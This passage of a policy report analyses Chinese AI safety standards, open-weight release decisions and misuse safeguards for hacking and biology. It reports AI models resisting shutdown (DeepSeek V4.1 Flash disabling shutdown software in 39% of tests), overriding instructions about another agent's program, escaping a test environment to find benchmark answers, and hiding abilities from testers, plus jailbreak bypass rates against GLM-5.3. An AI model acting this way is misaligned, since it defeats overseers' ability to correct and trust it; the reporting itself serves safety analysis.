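- A bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. The company samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 political and social risks. In a sample of 300 or more, it must refuse at least 95%.
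- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer. In a sample of 300 or more, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last bank includes questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". On paper, then, a company has to teach its model which political questions are acceptable, because it cannot pass by blocking them all.

The rules also limit training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy. The company must then check at least 4,000 items of the training data by hand, and 96% must pass. It must also check at least a tenth of the data with software, and 98% must pass. Developers who worry about biological weapons use the same basic method to remove hazardous material before training. Chinese companies already need the tools to do this, although the rules require them to screen for other material.

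The pass rates apply to each bank as a whole, with no minimum for any one risk. Suppose a company counts weapons questions as terrorism and uses them for all 50 terrorism questions in its main bank of 2,000. A model that gave dangerous answers to those 50 and handled everything else perfectly would score about 97.5%, well above the required 90%. If 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal test were also about weapons, the same model would refuse about 96% and pass again.

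By the same arithmetic, a model could fail every question about subversion and still pass, so the written thresholds alone don't explain why Chinese models are careful about politics. The CAC's own tests presumably matter more, as does the risk of trouble for the people who signed the report.

The standard also limits how cautious a model may be. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy information, and it must answer all others. A request for a working bomb would surely count as extreme, but a technical question about how a virus spreads between cells would not, even if the answer could help someone make the virus more dangerous. A company that blocked such questions, as the strictest American services do, would gain nothing in the assessment.

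The rules' most specific duties on hacking require companies to protect their own services. Companies must watch for data theft and for injection attacks, in which hidden instructions take over a model. They must also audit their own software for vulnerabilities. This may be another reason Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 better to resist hijacking than to refuse dangerous biology questions.

### The sentence about weapons

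The 2024 document mentioned misuse for mass harm once. In its general provisions, TC260 told companies to pay attention to the risk that people could use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. In the same passage, TC260 urged caution about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.

The passage is in chapter 4 of the document, but the assessment that companies had to submit covered only chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore report full compliance without having done anything about weapons. The drafters left the passage out when they turned the document into a national standard the following year.

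The drafters may have dropped the passage because it had no test questions or pass rate for an assessor to check. The rest of the 2025 standard fits this explanation, since it gives evaluation methods and expected results for nearly every requirement. But the officials and companies involved evidently knew about weapons misuse and still did not write a test for it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the gap. They may have thought the risk remote or considered it a matter for some other body.

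### Services, and what falls outside them

Both texts place their duties on service providers. The 2024 document defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public in China through a chat window or a programming interface. The 2025 standard's definition no longer mentions territory, but the standard still applies only to those who offer a service to the public. It mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

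Publishing a model's weights for download does not count as providing a service in this sense, and neither does downloading them and running them at home. An American company that hosts Kimi or GLM for American customers has no reason to file with the CAC. The filing rules therefore do not cover the settings in which CAISI and other foreign testers usually encounter Chinese models. China's new export controls do not change this, because open-weight releases would continue under them, as AI Safety in China reported in October 2026.

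The rules cover some copies of open models inside China. Under the 2024 document, a company that built a public service on someone else's model had to choose one that the CAC had on file, though the 2025 standard does not repeat this. For models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone, the 2025 standard requires the provider to include a security module that checks the model's output against a keyword library and updates itself when the device is online. The standard therefore covers models that run outside a company's data centre, but only as part of a product that a provider still controls.

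The standard's 90% pass rate applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, which makes political controls more likely to end up in the weights. A company that relied entirely on a separate filter to delete political answers would fail this part of the assessment, so it has to train the controls into the model. If it later publishes that model's weights, they will include the controls. A company can file one version and publish another, but keeping two versions takes extra work.

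Chinese regulators ask for trained refusals, and companies provide them even in models whose weights they publish. This weakens the argument that the companies neglect such training because users can strip refusals out of open models. TC260 could extend the same test to weapons by adding questions about them.

### Censorship in Chinese and in other languages

CAISI tests political censorship by asking a model questions and measuring how many of the Communist Party's talking points its answers agree with. In November 2025 it ran this test on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points, about as many as those of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

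CAISI calls the model highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in the other three languages. The score measures how far the answers lean towards the Party's view, not how often the model declines to answer. CAISI also warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in its earlier DeepSeek report, because it has since enlarged its set of questions.

The rules don't easily explain the gap between languages. Under the 2025 standard, which took effect five days before the model's release, companies should test in every language their service supports, and the standard specifically mentions English. If Moonshot had applied it equally to both languages, English answers would have been about as censored as Chinese ones. The company may have concentrated on Chinese because its users in China and the officials who review the service write in Chinese.

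The training data could also have produced much of the difference. For decades, Chinese censors have shaped what people publish in Chinese, and a model that learns from that text will pick up the official view on many subjects without being deliberately trained to. The 2024 document added to this effect by barring companies from training on information that the authorities had blocked. If the training data accounts for most of the score, the score is weaker evidence about Moonshot's safety work than it seems.

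### The argument from selective strictness

Chinese developers control what their models and apps tell users about politics because the law requires it. Many observers infer that these companies have the engineers, tools and discipline to restrict a model when they must. These observers conclude that if the same models help with hacking or answer dangerous questions about biology, the reason must be that nobody required the companies to prevent it.

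The inference is sound but limited. It shows that Chinese companies have at least some ability to train refusals or build filters, and that their total effort on safety is well above zero, which a foreign tester who looks only at weapons and hacking would miss. On this view, only a small share of that effort goes to preventing misuse.

One reply is that political filtering is easier. A company can do much of it with a keyword library of names, dates and slogans. Keywords don't separate dangerous science from legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner use the same words. Dangerous scientific answers are also harder to judge. An ordinary employee with a rule book can recognize praise for separatism, but it takes a virologist to tell whether a protocol would work.

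Refusing political questions also loses a company less business than refusing technical ones. Few customers leave a coding assistant because it won't discuss Tiananmen Square, but many would leave if it refused to debug network software or explain a security flaw. Chinese developers compete hard for these customers. A company with little money might therefore comply with the political rules and still be unable to afford a good misuse filter.

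The reply is most convincing for exploit development, where attackers and defenders make the same requests. It is less convincing for plainly dangerous requests, because training a model to refuse them takes about as much work as training it to refuse calls for subversion.

Political filtering is also harder than the reply implies. A keyword filter alone would block a student's question about when the Communist Party came to power, and the standard allows a model to refuse no more than 5% of acceptable questions. A company has to separate permitted questions about Chinese history from forbidden ones, much as it would have to separate ordinary virology from work on a weapon, although the political filtering needs fewer experts.

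The inference is also weak because of how testers make the comparison. CAISI used a jailbreak when it measured DeepSeek's compliance with malicious requests, but its account of the censorship test describes ordinary questions. For a fair comparison, a tester would have to ask the same model about both politics and weapons, using the same jailbreaks and languages.

Such a test might find that political controls are shallow as well. Asking Kimi K2 Thinking a question in Spanish avoids most of its censorship without a jailbreak. Labenz saw apps in China that delete an answer after showing it, which suggests that the trained model often produces answers the company wants to block. On this evidence, Chinese companies can get a model through an assessment, but it is unclear whether they could make one withstand a determined attacker, which the political rules do not require.

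A shortage of resources could also explain selective strictness. A start-up that has to keep 10,000 keywords up to date, label safety data and employ people to monitor its service will do that work first, because it cannot launch otherwise. It may then have nobody left to work on biological misuse. This explanation is reasonable for Moonshot or DeepSeek in their early years, but much less convincing for Alibaba and Tencent, which can meet the CAC's demands with a small part of their staff.

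### Official concern beyond content

Every September since 2024, TC260 has also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader document that it writes under the CAC's guidance. The Framework describes the risks of AI and recommends ways to deal with them. Its three versions show how far official concern has moved beyond forbidden content.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version of the framework as close to a declaration of principles. That version treated the loss of human control as an extreme scenario and listed it among indirect effects such as job losses and data centres' electricity use.

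Version 2.0 of the Framework came out on 15 September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap", according to China Daily. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang wrote that the Framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat version 2.0 as a roadmap for future standards and see it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

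The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further on cyberattacks. It warns that attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving orders in everyday language, and might build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems. Its preface says self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

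TC260 also counts it as a weakness of open models that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot repair every copy once a fault appears. American and British testers raise the same objections. TC260 criticises closed models too, because their makers alone decide on the safeguards and outsiders can hardly check them.

Biology has entered the discussion more recently. On 10 September 2026, four days before the release of version 3.0, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the combination of AI and biology. The newsletter had earlier described a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts that pointed to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and missile weapons. That report was released through the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises.

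All this makes it hard to argue that Chinese regulators are concerned only with political content. But the Framework is guidance, and in it TC260 still calls promoting innovation the first priority. In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the Framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The interviewer said it also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models.

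Binding law has changed less. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements. The same issue describes new guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents, which mention frontier risks only briefly.

After the release of version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, also discussed gaps in compliance work. He said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails, as quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He was speaking of guardrails in general, but if officials do not regularly test them, a company faces little regulatory risk from building weak ones against misuse.

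Duties based on Framework 3.0 could reach companies around May 2028 if they take as long as the requirements that TC260 released in February 2024, which came into force as a national standard after 20 months. They might also cover less than the framework does, just as the national standard left out the 2024 document's sentence about malware and weapons.

Concordia AI found that some Chinese developers were improving their misuse safeguards in the spring of 2026, even though the standard in force still had no test for weapons or hacking. Framework 2.0 and CAICT's new benchmark questions on dangerous uses had come out by then, so companies may have been preparing for rules they expected. They may also have become more worried about misuse as their models grew more capable.

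## Release decisions: open weights, hosted services and staged launches

China's filing rules apply to services, not to published weights, so each company largely decides for itself which models to publish and how well to protect them first. In 2024 Z.ai kept its best model closed. Li Zixuan, its director of product strategy, later told an interviewer that the success of DeepSeek's R1 had changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from hosting it. Li also said that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on a Chinese company's servers, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter that market. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite the interview to show that companies have their own reasons for openness, whether or not Beijing encourages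 it.

The strategy has won Chinese developers many users abroad. In 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, downloads of Chinese open models overtook downloads of American ones for the first time. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The Chinese companies make their money from products around the free model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this to the way Huawei sold telecoms equipment, with customers coming to depend on those products. Webster notes that Moonshot, and later Alibaba with Qwen 3.8, have also sought a share of revenue from outside companies that host their models.

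Scarce computing power also encourages companies to release their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. A company that cannot serve the whole world from its own servers gives up less by letting others host its model. Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can use them to tune their hardware to the model.

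The government has its own reasons to approve of open models. Ministries, banks and the military can run them offline on secret data, and no provider can cut them off. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that he also called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI in the same speech.

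None of these motives depends on how a model handles dangerous requests, and a lenient model can even be easier to sell. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach in 2026, the guardrails on leading American models hindered its work, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Safety also played no part in the dispute inside Alibaba that Cheung and Wang describe, in which engineers wanted to publish all the weights and managers wanted to protect the revenue from hosted access.

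### Copies that nobody can repair

When testers find a weakness in a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the fix at once. Google did this when it began to block dangerous biology questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch to it. Z.ai's Hugging Face model card, *GLM-5.3*, at one point showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Some of those downloads were probably repeats, but Z.ai cannot fix any of the copies people have downloaded.

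Trained refusals are a poor investment for a company that publishes its weights, because users can strip them out and the company cannot put them back. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo. A clever prompt cannot recover knowledge the model never learned, so an attacker has to collect the material and retrain the model, which takes computing power and skill.

Openness should therefore change which safeguards a company pays for, as well as how much it spends. A company that published its weights and worried about misuse would spend less on refusals and more on filtering its training data, and it would test what an attacker could modify the model to do. If a company did none of this, openness would be a weak explanation for its poor safeguards.

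### Leaving safety to the host

The people Labenz met in China most often argued that whoever hosts a model is responsible for its safety. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security. The United States has enough, but it already has stronger models.

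That reasoning applies better to rival states than to criminals. A small gang does not need to serve millions of users, and it can rent a hosted model instead of buying hardware. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as the American models it rivalled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

The argument also depends on hosts adding the safeguards that the developer left out. Agarwal found at least one host of Kimi K3 that had not added them. Hosts outside the developer's control can handle heavy traffic. In the week after its release on 17 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (small units of text) on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. It was the most-used model on the platform that week.

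A developer can use its licence to put pressure on hosts, though Z.ai did so only lightly with GLM-5.3. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review if they want to offer the model to outsiders, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). That threshold covers the giant cloud providers, which are the most likely to have safety teams already, and exempts the small hosts that an attacker would look for.

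The view that hosts are responsible makes more sense within China. Officials there reportedly believe they could order a dangerous model off the country's servers, and hosts must meet the CAC's requirements. Webster adds that going online in China involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise against them.

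Beijing has no such power abroad, and harm done there could reach China. A foreign attacker can download a Chinese model and use it against Chinese companies, and a pathogen released abroad would spread to China. Webster also expects that if a Chinese model caused a cyber catastrophe, other countries would blame China much as they did over Covid.

Chinese scholars know about this weakness. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that nobody can see where a model goes once people have modified it and passed it on. Officials may know about it too and still accept the risk. Webster's explanation is that China was already very vulnerable to foreign hackers, and that a new model makes a decisive difference only to attackers who had the skill, money and motive but lacked the tool. If so, accepting the risk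 reflects a judgement about how likely the harm is and has little to do with what companies can afford.

### Open releases in the United States

American developers have also published weights, and at least one tested beforehand what an attacker could do with them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, describes how the company's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

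OpenAI researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them with access to a web browser. They also trained it on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

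The method measures what the model can still do, on the assumption that users will remove its refusals. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals seem to have held up in CAISI's 2025 tests. Open release therefore did not stop OpenAI from training refusals or from testing what the model could do without them.

The comparison is somewhat too favourable to OpenAI. It earns its money from closed models, and gpt-oss was weaker than the best of them, so OpenAI could have cancelled the release without losing much. For Z.ai and Moonshot, the open model is the flagship. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026, is a closer match for them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) commits the company to safety tests, staged releases and research into whether a developer can remove dangerous abilities without making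 the model less intelligent. These are the company's own statements and don't show how well Inkling resists misuse, but they describe work that could be expected of a developer committed to openness. Some Chinese companies began to do parts of this work in 2026.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access, but held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety evaluation before publishing them on 28 August. A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as the public reason for delaying an open release (ChinaTechNews.com, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

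Z.ai had launched a model before publishing its weights in the past. In mid-June, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use GLM-5.2 while its weights were still unavailable. What was new in August was the reason Z.ai gave for the delay and the limits on who could use the model in the meantime.

Test results support this reason. By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours and GLM-5.2 solved 29. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable of developing exploits as the previous model.

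In its model card, Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. That seems a little inconsistent with Axios' report that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai may have wanted a model that finds flaws and been surprised by how well it exploited them. Either way, the company worked on improving one of the skills hackers use before it worked on containing the result.

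Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the published weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and anyone running downloaded weights doesn't have the filters that help protect Claude. Even so, a bypass rate of at least 64% means two weeks of extra work had not produced robust refusals.

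The delay may have done more for defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found over 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs before attackers could find them with the same model. Anthropic had similar aims when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out, however, that Z.ai's restrictions ended after two weeks, while Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

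Z.ai also stood to gain from the delay. Telling the public that a model is too good at hacking to publish immediately is effective advertising, and the wait was only two weeks. The model card compares GLM-5.3 with its rivals on 16 benchmarks, none of which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on its own service on 23 October. It said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The company said its published weights should not advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

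To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test asks a model to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
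| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The 9.5-point drop doubled the share of tasks the model failed. The difference matters most when an attack needs several exploits in a row. If an attacker needed three, and each succeeded independently at the rates in the table, the chance of all three succeeding would fall from about 74% to 53%. An attacker who can retry many times or choose among many targets would be hindered much less.

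The cuts look weaker next to the previous model. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have solved 57.2 points more than K3, and with them it still solved 47.7 points more:

share of the improvement removed = (90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

About five-sixths of the improvement remained. General training in coding and long tasks apparently makes a model much better at hacking even when the developer leaves hacking out of the training, which fits Z.ai's surprise at GLM-5.3. A company that sells coding models cannot remove the hacking ability that comes from general training without damaging its product.

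The filtering may also have come too late to cover all of the model's training data. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Unless Moonshot had already filtered K3's data, the filtering applied only to the data used in that further training.

Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tasks are or how closely they match the material the company removed. If the match is close, the test overstates how much the filtering would hinder a real attacker.

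By these figures, Moonshot kept its promise in a narrow sense. The uncut version would have surpassed DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, but the released version did not. K3.1 Pro therefore gave attackers little that they could not already get from DeepSeek's model. But Moonshot's limit is defined by the frontier, so it rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model, and Moonshot has not committed to a fixed level of safety.

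Moonshot's use of data filtering is still what one would expect from a developer that took both openness and misuse seriously. Struppek and colleagues found that K3.1 Pro's refusals are easy to undo, but the filtering will remain in every copy of the weights. Moonshot also trained a second version of the model to find out whether the filtering worked.

### DeepSeek's October results

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had stronger safety controls than its predecessors, according to tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public service, without funding or special access from the company. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut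 it down.

The model still had safety gaps. When the testers warned it of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

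These results concern what an agent does by itself, not whether V4.1 Flash refuses a person who asks for help with an attack. A company can improve one without the other. Still, the results count against the idea that DeepSeek neglects safety altogether. Together with Concordia AI's finding that V4 Pro 0813 was safer than the April version, they suggest the company has been working on several kinds of risk during 2026, even while it published a model that outscored K3.1 Pro at writing exploits.

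### The debate over curbing open weights

As the models improved, Chinese scholars began to propose limits on publishing them. At the court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would file basic models with a regulator, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would generally not publish technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to bar the release of any model whose weights could help make biological or chemical weapons or find software vulnerabilities. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the tiered approach to the public.

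Saxe (2026) makes a serious case against such limits in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before they release it. In his view, restrictions mainly hold defenders back, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI. Z.ai justified GLM-5.3 in similar terms, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after a breach is a good example of the defensive use he has in mind. A company that believes this could deliberately let its model write exploits, and a tester would have trouble distinguishing that policy from neglect.

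A wave of critical software flaws in October, which people had begun to call "Black October", challenged this argument, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) re-examined his own position. The case for openness also only ever applied to hacking. Software companies can repair a flaw in days, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly, so Saxe's reasoning does little to excuse the biology answers that CAISI got from Chinese models.

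Officials have moved more slowly than the scholars. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS says the options ranged up to a ban on public release. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the meetings also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. By these accounts, the ministry wanted to keep valuable technology in China rather than keep it from criminals, although a ban on publishing weights would do some of both.

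On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate or mutate malware and restrict exports of those that help find vulnerabilities. It cites the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, so the drafters were considering misuse as well as trade. But 12 of the other entries concern solar power, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as part of the ministry's routine management of technology trade.

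Analysts disagree about what the draft would mean for open weights. AI Safety in China expects open releases to continue, while Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees a possible shift away from them. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) points out that the draft treats transferring a technology differently from giving access to a service. If officials counted publishing weights as a transfer, companies would have a reason to keep their strongest models on their own servers, where filters and account bans work. The controls would not affect models already in circulation, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

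### Why companies acted in 2026

The rise in capability fits the timing best. Z.ai held its weights back when its exploit score had more than doubled, and Moonshot filtered its data when the score on its own test would otherwise have almost tripled. Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, weeks after the news of the ministry's meeting, which suggests that a signal from Beijing was not enough to make it show restraint. Moonshot may also have been alarmed in August, when K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin reports.

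Pressure from Beijing is more plausible for Z.ai, which was at the ministry's meeting. A company that fears a ban on open releases has good reason to show it can manage the risk itself, and a short, well-publicised delay is an easy way to do that. The October draft is a poor explanation for Moonshot's filtering, because the company announced K3.1 Pro only a week after it and must have prepared the training data well before then. Moonshot could still have been expecting such rules.

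American threats may have contributed to the decision to remove hacking data. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build K3, and people in Washington were discussing bans on open models from particular countries. Removing the data would not address the chip accusation, but it might help against a ban based on the danger of cyberattacks. A company with many foreign customers would want to look responsible even without these threats.

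These causes imply different things about what the companies care about. If they acted because their models had become more capable, they had considered earlier models too weak to be worth guarding, and they will probably take similar steps in biology as their models become more useful there. If they were responding to the Chinese government, they will probably guard first against the misuses officials fear most, starting with hacking, because it threatens the state's own systems. If they were worried mainly about the US government, they would favour measures that foreigners can see, and might drop them once the threat of US action passed.

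All three are consistent with companies that could have done more earlier and saw no need to. But the steps they took were among the easier ones. Z.ai waited two weeks, and Moonshot left out some data and trained an extra version to check the effect. Producing refusals that withstand a determined attacker takes dedicated staff months of work, and a shortage of staff and computing power could still explain why neither company did it.

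## Staffing, money and computing power

Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, an American safety nonprofit, is funded by a grant of $36 million, which is about a third of Z.ai's revenue for the year. Kai-Fu Lee's estimate that Chinese training budgets are under a tenth of those of the top American companies also suggests that Chinese developers have less money to spend.

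Text models bring in little money in China, although video generation sells well, so developers increasingly depend on foreign customers. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard this at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, as they describe in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. In *ChinAI #328*, Li summarises a Chinese article in which one developer advises AI start-ups to launch their products overseas.

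Chips are scarce as well as expensive. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. So Chinese companies still train their best models mostly on Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad. They also spend engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips, which American competitors don't have to do.

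New models also follow each other quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after it released GLM-5.2, so its two-week safety delay took up almost a quarter of that time. The strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested had taken more than six times as long as that 59-day gap to build. Customers who choose a model by its coding scores might never notice the difference in safety.

This is a reasonable account of why a start-up would skimp on safeguards, but these companies can spend more than their revenue suggests. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, which had risen to $65 billion by mid-July. Selling new shares worth 1% of that would have raised about six times its 2025 revenue. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its valuation rests partly on expected state support, so thin margins are a weaker excuse for its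 safeguards.

### How much computing power safety needs

Several people at the Shanghai conference argued that American chip restrictions make Chinese models less safe, because companies short of computing power test less thoroughly. They had a motive to argue this, since export controls were among their main grievances. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese delegation also wanted the controls lifted at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. It sent foreign-policy experts, while the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks.

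Basic tests need very little computing power. If a developer asked its model 10,000 dangerous questions and each answer took 5,000 tokens, the test would use 50 million tokens. In the week after its release, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about that many every second on OpenRouter alone. Any company that can train such a model has enough chips to test whether it answers questions about pathogens.

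Other safety work takes more computing power. Automated attacks that keep adapting to a model's defences need many more runs, and tests of agents can take hours each. Filters have to run on every message. If a filter adds 5% to the computing power needed for each answer, a company with no spare chips can serve about 5% fewer customers. A chip shortage could therefore explain limited filters and refusals that fail under sustained attack, but not a failure to run simple tests.

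Outsiders also can't easily tell how much testing a company does. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had tested V3.2's safety before releasing it in late 2025. But *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) says that DeepSeek reportedly tests for frontier risks internally without publishing the results.

### What job postings show

Job advertisements can show what a company is trying to build. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a June analysis for the research group Epoch AI, examines openings listed on the careers sites of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It compares the experience they required with that required at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

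The start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot were mostly hiring people to improve language models or build products on them, while ByteDance and Alibaba were also hiring for robotics and wearable devices. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger companies' supply chains and their greater freedom to take big risks in research. Since ByteDance and Alibaba can afford robotics teams, they can presumably also afford a few people to work on misuse.

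The study doesn't show whether any of the six companies were hiring safety staff. Its published table covers eight areas, including coding, companion chatbots, robotics and voice, but not safety. The 1,604 postings may still have included safety jobs that don't appear in the table.

The Chinese postings asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at the American companies. Part of that gap comes from counting some postings with no stated requirement as zero years. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. Inexperience could matter for misuse safeguards, because an engineer just out of university can write examples of requests to refuse but may not recognise a dangerous step in a virology protocol.

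Companies may, however, require little experience for reasons other than a lack of money. The Chinese government presses universities and employers to recruit on campus, and ByteDance, which could afford experienced people, has a programme for students and recent graduates. DeepSeek's founder says he hires for ability over experience.

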